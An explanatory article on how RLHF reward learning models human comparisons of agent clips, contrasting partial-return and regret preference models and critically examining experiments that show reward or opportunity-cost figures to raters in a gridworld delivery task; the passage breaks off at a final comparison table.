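# Showing Reward, Regret and Outcome Information to People Who Compare Agent Trajectories

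## What does a reward-learning algorithm assume when a person picks the better of two clips?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it learns to maximise its total reward. Somebody has to supply the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers. This is difficult because the agent will optimise whatever the function rewards, including behaviour its author did not intend to reward.

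With comparisons, nobody has to write the reward function by hand. A person, called the rater, watches two short clips of an agent and says which is better. Each clip shows a segment, which is a sequence of states and the actions that led from one to the next. An algorithm looks for the reward function that best accounts for the raters' answers, and the agent trains on this learned reward. Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017, and it has since become a standard step in training chatbots under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

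An answer such as "the left one" contains no reward values. To infer rewards from such answers, the algorithm needs a preference model, which is an assumed rule that gives the probability that a rater picks one segment over another under a given reward function. The algorithm's designer chooses this rule, and the most common choice fits raters' actual behavior rather badly.

### The delivery task

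Much of the evidence comes from one small task, in which people judge a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) used it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) reused it for most of their experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

The van moves one cell up, down, left or right. Reaching the destination earns +50 and hitting a sheep earns −50, and either one ends the episode. Any other move earns −1 on a white cell or −2 on brick, with +1 added if the cell holds a coin and −1 if it holds a roadblock. The van can collect the same coin repeatedly, but even on a white cell the coin only brings the move's reward up to 0. A van that steers into a house or off the map stays where it is and receives the reward for the surface under it. From every cell, the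 best plan ends at the destination. Knox and colleagues designed the task so that people would easily spot bad driving but have trouble working out the best route from most cells, a combination they considered typical of real tasks.

The experimenters set these numbers and taught them to the raters, so the task has a true reward that the experimenters can check everything else against. In real use, the true reward is the rater's own, and nobody else knows it.

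### From answers to a reward function

Write $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ for the two segments and $\hat r$ for a candidate reward function. The preference model turns $\hat r$ into $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$, the probability that the rater picks the first segment. The algorithm then adjusts $\hat r$ to make this sum, the cross-entropy loss, as small as it can:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big]$$

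The pair $\mu_1, \mu_2$ records the answer as 1 and 0 if the rater picked the first segment, 0 and 1 if the rater picked the second, and a half each if the rater had no preference. The loss is the sum, over all the answers, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual pick. A pick adds 0.693 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, 0.105 if the probability was 0.9, and 2.303 if it was 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

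Experimenters who know the true reward can also substitute it for $\hat r$ in this loss. The average loss per answer then measures how well the preference model predicts people's choices.

### Partial return and regret

The formula leaves $P$ open. Most work fills it in with partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment, and *SP3O* (2026), a recent method for learning from comparisons without a separate reward model, still describes this as the usual assumption. For a segment of $n$ moves the partial return is

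$$\Sigma_\sigma r = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. A logistic function turns the difference between two partial returns into a probability:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r \,-\, \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r)}}$$

If two segments have equal reward sums, the rater is predicted to choose either one with probability 0.5. The probability of choosing the segment with the higher sum is 0.73 if it leads by 1 and 0.95 if it leads by 3. The formula follows from the Luce-Shepard choice rule in psychology and economics, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its score. Raters can therefore make mistakes, and are most likely to when the sums are close. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes how decisive the simulated rater is but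 not which behaviour is best, so researchers fit that scale before they compare preference models.

Partial return counts only the rewards within the clip. Suppose the van stands ten moves from the destination on plain white road. In clip A it drives three cells towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. In clip B it drives three cells the other way and ends on a coin, for rewards of −1, −1 and 0 and a partial return of −2. Under the rule, the probability that a person picks clip B is 0.73, but probably few people would pick it.

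What the sum leaves out is where the van could go next. The state value $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts optimally from there on. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total if it first takes action $a$ and acts optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a,s') + V^*(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. Subtract $Q^*(s,a)$ from $V^*(s)$ and the remainder is what the action threw away. Regret adds this up over the segment:

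$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

A segment made up of optimal actions has a regret of 0, and every mistake adds to it. If actions have certain results, as the van's do, the values of the states in between cancel and a simpler expression remains:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)\big)$$

(With the sign reversed, this second expression is the change in expected return, which differs from regret once luck enters.) For the two clips the sums are short. The starting cell is worth 41, nine moves at −1 followed by +50. Clip A costs 3 and ends on a cell worth 44, so its regret is 0. Clip B costs 2 and ends thirteen moves out on a cell worth 38, so its regret is 5. The regret preference model puts regrets into the same logistic function, the lower one now having the advantage:

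$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) \,-\, \text{regret}(\sigma_1))}}$$

Clip A comes out at 0.993.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the same disagreement with a car. In one clip it speeds towards a brick wall, and in the other it escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first clip, because the scrape lowers reward and the first clip ends before the car hits the wall. The two statistics agree if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode, because then no later reward is left out.

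The regret model makes a demanding assumption, that the rater can recognise good play on sight. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will hold less well when the rater has less expertise, and they deliberately designed their own map to make good play hard to recognise.

### Which rule fits people who see only the clips?

The plain interface shows the two clips side by side, with no scores, under the question "Which path do you prefer?" The rater can answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers discard the "can't tell" answers.

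For their 2022 study, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants learned the rewards as dollar amounts, drove the van themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers dropped 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension survey and another 35 who at some point preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 choices from 50 raters. The average losses below use the true reward in the formula, with the scale fitted on separate parts of the data.

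| Preference model | Loss per choice (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Free weights on start value, partial return and end value | 0.548 |

The regret model improves on a coin flip by about 1.6 times as much as the partial return model does, but neither fits people's choices closely. The regret model's loss of 0.573 is equivalent to giving every clip people picked a probability of about 0.56, and the partial return model's loss of 0.620 is equivalent to about 0.54. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, changed none of the losses.

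The last row of the table shows where regret differs from the raters' choices. Knox and colleagues fitted weights to the data for the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. Pure regret would need weights of −1, 1 and 1, and pure partial return 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. The raters gave the value of the van's end state almost as much weight as regret requires, but the value of its start state only about half as much.

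There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. Nearly two thirds of the recruits are missing from the data, so the result describes people who understood the task and were paying attention. Knox and colleagues also picked many of the pairs because the two rules disagree on them, and a random set of pairs would probably show a smaller difference. The direction of the gap looks solid, however. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later counted how often raters picked the segment with the better statistic, with no allowance for random error. In all four of their control groups on tasks with predictable moves, regret matched more choices than partial return did, by between 7 and 15 percentage points, though the groups were small (three of the four had nine or ten people). In one of those groups, nine raters who saw the plain interface made 434 choices, of which 69.9% agreed with regret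 and 54.8% with partial return.

### What a wrong rule does to the learned reward

The algorithm returns a reward function even if its designer assumed the wrong rule for how people choose, and the output doesn't reveal the mistake. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what the algorithm learns when raters choose by regret but it assumes they choose by partial return. Both rules add up one number per move and put the difference between the two clips' totals into the same logistic function, so the algorithm can still fit the raters' answers. But the number it learns for each move is that move's negated regret, known as the optimal advantage, and it treats this number as reward.

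On the white road of the earlier example, every move has a true reward of −1. A function that can score each move separately would instead give 0 to a move towards the destination and −2 to a move away from it. These scores would be wrong if the destination changed, whereas a reward of −1 per white cell would still be right.

On the original map the damage can be mild. The best move in each state scores exactly 0 and every other move scores less, so an agent that maximises the total still drives well. The 2023 paper gives this as one reason why partial return has worked decently in practice despite fitting people's choices poorly. But estimates are never exact. If the estimated scores around some loop of cells add up to more than 0, the agent gains by circling forever and never delivers anything.

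In the 2022 study, the choice of rule also affected what the van learned from human answers. With the first batch of about 1,400 choices, rewards learned under partial return always produced worse driving than random moves, while those learned under regret always produced near-optimal driving. Partial return did badly partly because quite different reward functions can imply identical choices under it. Knox and colleagues then collected extra pairs specifically to help partial return. After that, both rules produced near-optimal driving with about 180 or more choices, and regret did so more often when there were fewer choices.

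One remedy is to change the model to fit people better. Regret is one attempt, and others have followed. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) adds to the partial return the rater's own estimate of the end state's value, which may be wrong. *SP3O* uses a model between partial return and regret, in which the rater has to understand how things would continue under the agent's present behaviour but need not know the optimal behaviour. Better-fitting models tend to need more computation. Under regret, the algorithm must compute the best achievable future for each candidate reward function it tries, which is slow, and on large problems it can only approximate the answer.

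The other remedy keeps the model and changes the interface so that people choose more as the model assumes. Knox and colleagues suggested nudging raters this way at the end of their 2022 paper, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took it up. They argue that no formula will match people's choices exactly, because people differ and their choices have causes that are hard to model. A designer may also want a particular rule because, for instance, it allows a simpler algorithm or needs fewer answers. They aim to influence how raters turn their values into a choice without changing the values themselves. They tried training raters to apply a rule, rewording the question, and, most directly, printing the relevant statistic beside each clip. All of this concerns behaviour that unfolds over several steps. The differences between the rules largely disappear when people judge a single reply, as they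 do in most chatbot training.

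## Which numbers can be shown beside a clip, and how is each computed?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues began with an interface that shows numbers beside the clips. They call these numbers "privileged" information because the software needs the true reward to compute them. A plainer name for the interface is a "true-reward display".

Before comparing any clips, the raters drove the van on practice maps while the screen showed four figures, labelled "score", "best possible score from start", "best possible score given your moves" and "opportunity cost". During the comparisons, one group saw the score beside each clip, another saw the other three figures, and a control group saw only the clips. The control group had therefore also learned what an opportunity cost is, and the groups differed only in what was on the screen while they chose.

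### What the four labels mean

The "score" is the partial return, $\Sigma_\sigma r$. The display lists the score's reward components beside it, so a rater can see that a clip with a score of −1 lost 3 to gas (the penalty for driving on white road) and gained 2 from coins. Anyone who remembers the reward for each type of cell can check the score by watching the clip and adding up the rewards.

The "best possible score from start" is $V^*(s_0)$, the value of the clip's first state. The raters, who had learned the rewards as sums of money, read that it was "the most money the vehicle could have made from the start". This score depends only on the cell where the clip begins, not on what the van does in the clip.

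The "best possible score given your moves" is $\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)$, the score so far plus the value of the state where the clip stops. It treats the clip's moves as done and assumes perfect driving afterwards. It was explained as "the most money the vehicle can make from the start", with the qualification "including the route you've taken so far". The word "your" fits the practice maps, where the rater drove, but not the clips, where the rater didn't choose the van's moves.

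The "opportunity cost" is regret, and the labels map directly onto its formula:

$$\underbrace{\text{regret}(\sigma)}_{\text{opportunity cost}} = \underbrace{V^*(s_0)}_{\text{best possible score from start}} - \underbrace{\big(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)\big)}_{\text{best possible score given your moves}}$$

Raters read that this number was "the difference between the two", and also the "minimum amount of money lost by taking your route instead of the best route". It is a minimum because the second figure assumes that the van makes no mistakes after the clip ends, and any later mistakes would increase the loss. In a random task, the difference would also include the effects of luck.

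A rater who relies on the numbers has to read them in opposite directions, because a high score is good and a high opportunity cost is bad.

### One pair of clips, worked through

An invented pair of clips, which no rater judged, shows how far the figures can diverge. It resembles the pair in the previous section but has a shorter road and a second coin. The van starts on white road, six moves from the destination, and makes three moves in each clip. In clip A, it drives three cells towards the destination. In clip B, it drives three cells away, and the first two hold coins.

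| Figure | Formula | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | $\Sigma_\sigma r$ | −3 | −1 |
| End-state value (not displayed) | $V^*(s_n)$ | 48 | 44 |
| Best possible score from start | $V^*(s_0)$ | 45 | 45 |
| Best possible score given your moves | $\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)$ | 45 | 43 |
| Opportunity cost | $V^*(s_0) - (\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n))$ | 0 | 2 |

The starting cell is worth 45, from five moves at −1 each and +50 for the move that reaches the destination. Clip A loses 3 to gas and ends three moves from the destination. The remaining rewards are −1, −1 and +50, so its end state is worth 48. Clip B also loses 3 to gas but picks up two coins, for a score of −1. It ends nine moves from the destination, and on the way back the van crosses both coin cells and collects the coins again, because coins stay in place. The eight moves before the last one therefore total −6, and the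 end state is worth 44.

B is better by 2 on score, but A is better by 2 on opportunity cost. The probability that a person prefers A is therefore about 0.12 under the partial return model and about 0.88 under the regret model. Both probabilities are calculated without rescaling the rewards.

Clip B loses only 2, even though the van drives three cells the wrong way and three cells back. Those six extra moves cost 6 in gas, but the van picks up a coin on four of them. The first move away from the destination has a regret of 1, the second 0 and the third 1. The second has no regret because it leads from one coin cell to another, so the coins picked up going there and back cover the gas. The display shows only the total, so a rater can't tell from it which moves were mistakes.

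### Finding the best possible scores

Calculating the score takes a few additions. Calculating the other three figures requires $V^*$, which a computer has to find by solving the task. On a small map the usual method is value iteration, which both Knox and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use to find the best behaviour under a learned reward. It starts by giving every cell a value of 0. It then goes over the map repeatedly, setting each cell's value to the highest total it can get by adding a move's reward to the current value of the cell that move leads to. On the road in the example, the first pass gives 50 to the cell next to the destination, the second gives 49 to the cell behind it, and the sixth gives 45 to the cell where the van starts. The values are final once a pass changes nothing.

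The procedure uses the reward for each move and the rules of the task (its dynamics), which specify where each move leads and what remains on the map afterwards. Suppose the programmer wrongly assumed that coins vanish once the van has collected them. Clip B's score would still be −1, but the van would no longer collect any coins on the way back. The end state would then be worth 42 instead of 44, and the opportunity cost would rise from 2 to 4, even though the reward for a coin had not changed.

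Many tasks also count later rewards for less than immediate ones, which adds another ingredient. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Knox and colleagues give the discounted version of the formula:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^n V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

The delivery study sets $\gamma$ to 1, so rewards are not discounted. A much steeper discount, with $\gamma$ at 0.5, would flip the ranking of the two invented clips. The destination would be too far off to be worth the gas, and the best plan from the start would be to shuttle between the two coins for ever, for a total of 0. Clip A would have an opportunity cost of 0.375 and clip B 0.25. Whoever builds the display has to pick a discount factor, and it is not obvious which one would match a given rater's own. Knox and colleagues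 point out that a rater's discounting cannot be observed, and that research in psychology and economics has found that people do not typically discount by a constant factor per step.

Large tasks have too many states to go over each one. An alternative is to collect a set of ready-made plans, work out what each would earn from a given state, and use the highest result as the state's value. Knox and colleagues do something close to this when their learning algorithm needs values for many candidate reward functions. This estimate can fall below the true optimal value but can't exceed it. If the plans worked well near the destination but badly further out, they might put the value of the starting cell at 40 instead of 45 while getting clip A's end state right at 48. The screen would then show an opportunity cost of −5 for a clip whose true regret is 0. Regret can never be negative, so this could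 confuse a rater who had learned what the label means.

### When the starting cell matters

In the worked pair both clips begin in the same cell, and the value of that cell has no influence on which clip comes out ahead. The regret model uses only the difference between two regrets. Written out, with $s_0$ as the common starting state and $s_n^1$ and $s_n^2$ as the two end states, that difference is

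$$\begin{aligned}
\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) &= \big[V^*(s_0) - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r - V^*(s_n^2)\big] - \big[V^*(s_0) - \Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - V^*(s_n^1)\big] \\
&= \big[\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r + V^*(s_n^1)\big] - \big[\Sigma_{\sigma_2} r + V^*(s_n^2)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The two copies of $V^*(s_0)$ cancel, leaving the difference between the clips' best possible scores given the moves. In the example this is 45 − 43 = 2, the same as the gap between the opportunity costs. An interface that shows only clips with a common start could print that one figure and leave out the other two.

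Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made this simplification in their later experiment on training raters, where both clips in a pair always started in the same cell, and they never introduced the start value. They taught one group the "score so far", the "biggest possible score increase" (the value of the end state) and the "biggest possible final score" (the sum of the two), and told that group to prefer the clip with the higher sum.

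The shortcut fails when the clips have different starts. An invented clip C starts closer to the destination than clip A, three moves away on a cell worth 48. The van backs away one cell, returns, and then moves one cell closer. Its score is −3, the same as A's. It ends on a cell worth 49, so its best possible score given the moves is 46, one more than A's. But C could have scored 48 from its start, so its moves lost 2, while A's lost nothing. A rater who went by opportunity cost would therefore pick A, while one who went by the best possible score given the moves would pick C, which is ahead only because it started closer.

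Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the clips in the first batch of comparisons for the true-reward display had different starting states, so the display needed the start value. Raters who see no numbers tend to give this value too little weight. The opportunity cost already includes the subtraction, so raters don't have to do it themselves.

Knox and colleagues also tested a preference model in which people ignore the start value. It uses the score plus the end-state value, the same sum as the "best possible score given your moves", and differs from each of the two main models by one term. When the researchers learned reward functions from the choices, the regret model did as well as this one or better.

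### When the two displays must agree

The score and the opportunity cost often favour the same clip, and a rearrangement from Knox and colleagues makes it possible to say exactly when. Write $\Delta V$ for the change in state value over a clip, its end value minus its start value. Then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1) = \big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\big) + \big(\Delta V_1 - \Delta V_2\big)$$

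The first bracket is the gap in score, and the second is everything the score leaves out. For clips A and B, the first bracket is −2. Clip A improves the van's position from 45 to 48 and clip B worsens it from 45 to 44, so the second bracket is 3 − (−1) = 4 and the total is 2. The score and the total favour different clips only when the second bracket has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude, as it is here.

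Raters respond to the change in state value (the second bracket) even when they see no numbers. Knox and colleagues looked at pairs with a score gap of 1, then at pairs with a gap of 2, and found that raters' choices still correlated with this change (rank correlations of about 0.3 or more).

The displays always agree when the second bracket is 0. This happens when both clips share a start state and an end state, as with two routes between the same pair of cells. It also happens when both clips share a start and run to the end of the episode, as in the case mentioned earlier, because both end values are then 0. Suppose the van starts three moves from the destination, with a sheep in the next cell. If it drives straight to the destination, it scores −1 − 1 + 50 = 48, with an opportunity cost of 0. If it hits the sheep, it scores −50, with an opportunity cost of 98. The gap is 98 by either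 measure, so the two preference models give identical probabilities. For such pairs, a designer gains nothing by computing values and can show the plain score.

### What each display requires

The software needs the reward function to show a score. For the other three figures, it also needs the dynamics and an optimal plan, or at least the values that such a plan would earn.

A designer could relax the last requirement by showing an estimated value. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* defines the bootstrapped return as a clip's reward sum plus an approximate value for its end state. The definition does not require that value to come from an optimal plan or correct dynamics, so the 42 for clip B's end state would qualify, even though it came from the programmer who thought that coins vanish. A display of this sum would be easier to build than an exact one, but it would still need the reward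 function for the first term, and any error in the estimate would appear in the figure that the rater sees.

Some useful information needs no reward function. The software can use the recording alone to mark the cells where a clip starts and ends, count the coins the van collected, or show whether the van reached the destination. If the recording continues past the end of the clip, the software can also show what happened next.

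| What the rater sees | What the software needs |
|---|---|
| The start and end states | The clip |
| Events in the clip, such as coins collected or destination reached | The clip |
| Events after the clip | A longer recording |
| Score, with its components | The clip and the reward function |
| Score plus an estimated end-state value | The clip, the reward function and a value estimate, which may be wrong |
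| Best possible score from start | The start state, the reward function, the dynamics and an optimal plan from the start state |
| Best possible score given your moves | The clip, the reward function, the dynamics and an optimal plan from the end state |
| Opportunity cost | The clip, the reward function, the dynamics and optimal plans from both states |

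## How far do raters' choices move when the true numbers are shown?

In the true-reward display experiment of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, raters who saw each clip's score chose the higher-scoring clip 75.3% of the time, compared with 48.6% for raters who saw only the clips. Raters who saw each clip's opportunity cost (regret) chose the clip with lower regret 75.8% of the time, compared with 55.9% without the display. These gaps of 27 and 20 percentage points are probably too large, because the groups judged different mixes of clips. A worst-case adjustment for this still leaves gaps of about 10 and 9 points.

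### The experiment

The researchers recruited people on Mechanical Turk and paid them $5 each. Recruits had to live in the United States, have completed at least 100 other studies on the site and have an approval rating of at least 99%. The researchers mistakenly did not show recruits the consent form. They reported the mistake to their ethics board, which allowed them to use the data.

All raters saw all four figures on the practice maps. When they then compared clips, 39 raters saw the score, 43 saw the opportunity cost and its two parts, and the 42 in the control group saw no figures. Each rater judged 35 to 50 pairs, and no two raters saw the same pair.

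The researchers asked raters "Which shows better behavior?" and changed the question to "Which path do you prefer?" in later experiments. The earlier wording may have made people more likely to judge how well the van drove, and so to choose by regret. It can't explain the differences between the groups, though, because they all read the same question.

Nobody told the raters to use the figures, so the experiment measured only the effect of showing them. An explicit instruction might have shifted the raters' choices further.

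### Two measures of the change

The percentages above are noiseless accuracies. Raters could also answer "same", so the control group's 48.6% doesn't mean it did worse than guessing. If "same" answers count as choices, a rule that names a winner whenever two scores differ will miss all of them.

The control group's choices matched regret only 55.9% of the time, compared with 69% to 73% for raters who saw no figures in the same paper's later experiments with predictable moves. Those later raters were recruited from a different site, Prolific, and both clips in each of their pairs began in the same cell. In the display experiment, most pairs had clips that began in different cells, and showing the opportunity cost meant raters didn't have to account for that difference themselves. Some of the benefit of showing it may therefore come from the different starting cells, and it might help less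 when both clips start in the same cell.

Noiseless accuracy counts a choice between scores of 48 and −50 the same as a choice between −2 and −3. The researchers' main comparison uses the average cross-entropy loss under the true reward, which also depends on the gap between the scores. They compared a display group's loss with the control group's, using the same preference model for both.

This comparison includes a scaling step, in which the researchers looked for the reward multiplier that gave each group the lowest loss under each model. Suppose that one clip scores −1 and another scores −3, and three quarters of raters pick the first. With the rewards as taught, the partial return model gives the first clip a probability of 0.88, which is too high, and the average loss is 0.627. Multiplying every reward by 0.55 lowers the probability to 0.75 and the loss to 0.562.

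They tried 25 factors, including 0 and some negative ones. They describe the range as roughly −1 to 1, but the formula they give only produces values between about −0.1 and 0.1. A limit that low could hide part of the effect, because the model could never confidently predict the choices of raters who reliably follow small differences in score. However, the direction of the result was the same at every positive factor they tried. The score group had the lowest loss of the three groups under the partial return model, and the opportunity cost group had the lowest under the regret model.

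The researchers tested whether chance could explain the differences. They tested the losses with a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the two groups' choices by the probability the model gave them and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. They tested the accuracies with Fisher's exact test, which compares the numbers of matching and non-matching choices. All four comparisons gave p-values below 0.01, so if every choice were independent, chance alone would produce differences this large less than 1% of the time.

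### The groups judged different mixes of clips

The researchers collected the choices in two batches. Every clip in the first batch lasted three moves. In the second, one clip in each pair lasted three moves and the other ended sooner because the van had reached the destination or a sheep. Knox and colleagues had added pairs of this kind in 2022 to help partial return. The control group judged far fewer of the early-ending pairs.

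| Group | Choices on three-move pairs | Choices on early-ending pairs | Early-ending share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,418 (42 raters) | 375 (8 raters) | 21% |
| Score shown | 1,359 (39 raters) | 1,173 (25 raters) | 46% |
| Opportunity cost shown | 1,501 (43 raters) | 1,030 (22 raters) | 41% |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues almost certainly calculated their accuracies over both batches, although they do not say so outright. They report one accuracy for each group's whole dataset, and they give the size of the smallest dataset as 1,793 choices, which is the control group's total over the two batches. Knox and colleagues also combined their batches.

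The mix of pairs matters because early-ending pairs are often easy to judge. If the van reaches the destination in one clip and is still on the road in the other, the scores differ by about 50, and many people would choose the higher-scoring clip without seeing any number. The control group might have been more accurate if it had judged as many of these pairs as the display groups did.

The published counts put a limit on how much higher. Suppose the control raters matched the score on all 375 of their early-ending pairs. They matched it on about 871 of their 1,793 choices overall, so the other 496 matches must have come from the 1,418 three-move pairs, a rate of 35.0%. Now give the control group the same mix as the score group, with 46.3% early-ending pairs:

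$$0.463 \times 100\% + 0.537 \times 35.0\% \approx 65\%$$

For regret, the control raters had about 1,002 matches. Taking away 375 leaves 627 on the three-move pairs, a rate of 44.2%, and the opportunity cost group had 40.7% early-ending pairs:

$$0.407 \times 100\% + 0.593 \times 44.2\% \approx 67\%$$

The most this reweighting can produce is 65% and 67%, because any lower accuracy on the early-ending pairs would give a lower figure. This adjustment, which the researchers do not report, reduces the gap for score from 27 points to 10 and the gap for regret from 20 to 9.

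The displays would have had a clear effect on the three-move pairs even in the worst case, where the choices of raters who saw a display matched it on every early-ending pair. In that case, 54% of three-move choices would match the score with the display and 35% without it. For regret, the shares would be 59% and 44%.

For score, the truth may be fairly close to the worst case. The researchers discarded every rater who ever preferred a clip that ended with the van hitting a sheep to one that didn't, so no remaining rater went against the score in that way. For regret, the assumption is more generous. A van that drives perfectly towards the destination has zero regret whether or not the clip shows it arriving. Two good clips can therefore tie on regret, and a rater who prefers the one that shows the arrival doesn't match regret.

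The limit accounts only for the balance between the two batches. No two raters saw the same pair, so the three-move pairs in one group may also have been harder than those in another, and reweighting doesn't correct for that.

The loss comparison has the same weakness. With rewards multiplied by 0.1, a choice that agrees with a score gap of 52 adds about 0.006 to the total loss, while one that agrees with a gap of 2 adds about 0.6. If most raters agree with the score on early-ending pairs, a group that judges more of those pairs will have a lower average loss even if the display didn't affect anyone's choices. The researchers have released the choices, so anyone could repeat both comparisons on the three-move pairs alone.

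### Who is in the data?

The tests treat each choice as independent, but every rater made dozens of choices. Someone who ignores the figures on one pair will probably ignore them on the next, so 40 choices from one person are weaker evidence than one choice each from 40 people. If different people judged the two batches, the control group had 50 raters, the score group 64 and the opportunity cost group 65.

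The published results don't include the correlation between choices by the same rater, but an assumed value can illustrate how much it matters. If the correlation in whether two choices by the same rater match the statistic were 0.1, the control group's 1,793 choices would provide about as much information as 400 independent ones. The original gaps would still be about 8 and 6 times their standard errors, and the worst-case gaps about 3 times. Clustering on this scale would weaken the evidence, but chance still wouldn't be a likely explanation.

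The missing raters are a harder problem. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded people who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a comprehension survey and those who preferred hitting a sheep. A data management error then erased the record of these exclusions, so we don't know how many people each group lost. The number could be large, since Knox and colleagues dropped 93 of 143 recruits under similar rules in 2022. It could also differ between groups, as it did in a later experiment on training raters, where the researchers discarded 9 of 19 people in each of two groups but only 1 of 11 in the third.

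The sheep rule is a particular problem because it drops people based on choices they made after the groups had begun to see different screens. A careless rater in the score group may avoid the sheep clip because −50 appears beside it, and so stay in the data. In the control group, the same person might choose the sheep and be dropped. The score group could then keep more of its careless raters than the control group. This would raise the score group's accuracy if they rely on the numbers, and lower it if they mostly click at random.

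It is also unclear whether the control data were new or reused from the 2022 dataset. The control group made 1,793 choices and, on the count above, had 50 raters. The 2022 dataset has 1,812 choices from 50 raters, collected on the same site by the same procedure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't say that they reused it, and they say they randomly assigned people to groups in all their experiments. Reuse would also be hard to reconcile with the lost record, because the 2022 exclusions are known.

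However, only 8 of the 55 raters who judged early-ending pairs were in the control group. If raters had been assigned evenly at random, a control group this small would occur less than 1% of the time, although exclusions or a deliberately uneven split could also explain this. If the control choices do date from 2022, the researchers recruited the groups at different times, so random assignment no longer rules out other differences between them.

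### Did the raters just learn the reward better?

The figures might have changed choices simply by helping raters who had forgotten what a coin or a brick cell was worth. These raters could work out the values from the screen and then apply whatever rule they already used more accurately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raise this objection and accept that some of this may have happened, but they expect the effect to be small.

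Part of the paper's answer is that the raters already understood the reward, because the survey had removed those who didn't. Its seven questions covered the goal of the task, what happens when the van runs into a house, a sheep or a roadblock, what brick costs, and whether roadblocks and brick are ever worth driving over. This is reasonable evidence that the remaining raters knew the basic rewards, although the cutoff allowed several wrong answers. None of the questions asked for the best route from a cell or how much that route would earn.

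Their better argument comes from comparing the groups. If a display only taught raters the reward, both preference models should have become better at predicting the choices of the group that saw it. Instead, partial return best fitted the score group's choices, and regret best fitted the opportunity cost group's.

Plots of the choices support the same conclusion. In the control group, raters' choices depended on both the score and how the van's position changed. In the score group, the change in position had much less influence, and the score alone separated most of the choices. Learning more about the reward gives people no reason to stop caring where the van ends up, so this pattern strongly suggests that the score display changed the rule people used, although the researchers judged the pattern by eye.

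The case is weaker for the opportunity cost, because showing it may change what a rater knows without changing the rule she uses to choose. A rater may already want to reward good driving but be unable to see the best route. Showing her the opportunity cost gives her the missing information, so her choices move towards regret. The learning algorithm benefits whether her rule or her information has changed. The difference matters to a designer who wants to replace the display with an instruction to reward good decisions, because the instruction wouldn't tell the rater which route is best.

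### When the number and the clip disagree

Even with the exact figure on screen, about a quarter of choices did not match it. The group averages don't show whether some raters ignored the figures or every rater gave them some weight and sometimes overruled them. If some raters in the score group always followed the score and the rest chose like the control group, the followers would make up 52% of the group with a control accuracy of 48.6%, or 29% if the true figure is 65%.

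The plots suggest that raters who saw the score mostly followed it, even when regret favoured the other clip. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes people doing the opposite. Its method starts from a rough reward function for a robot and uses human comparisons to learn a correction. To test it, five volunteers judged clips of a simulated robot arm trying to open a window. The budget was 400 comparisons, 20 after every 10,000 training steps.

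The volunteers read a description of the task and did a short practice round. They then saw pairs of animations with each clip's total reward printed above it, and pressed an arrow key to choose one. The researchers asked them to avoid ties and said they could use the totals to decide when they were unsure.

Cao and colleagues use an example to show that the volunteers didn't simply copy the numbers. They report that when the totals conflicted with how the clips looked, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total. Their explanation is that a clip can earn a high reward even though the movement looks clumsy or indirect to a person.

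This claim covers only conflicts like the one in the illustration, and Cao and colleagues don't report how often such conflicts came up or how many choices went each way. With five volunteers, "most" could mean three people. No group judged the clips without totals, so we can't tell how much the totals changed the volunteers' choices, if at all. The robot learned faster with the new method than with an established one called PEBBLE, but that result compares learning methods rather than displays.

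| | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
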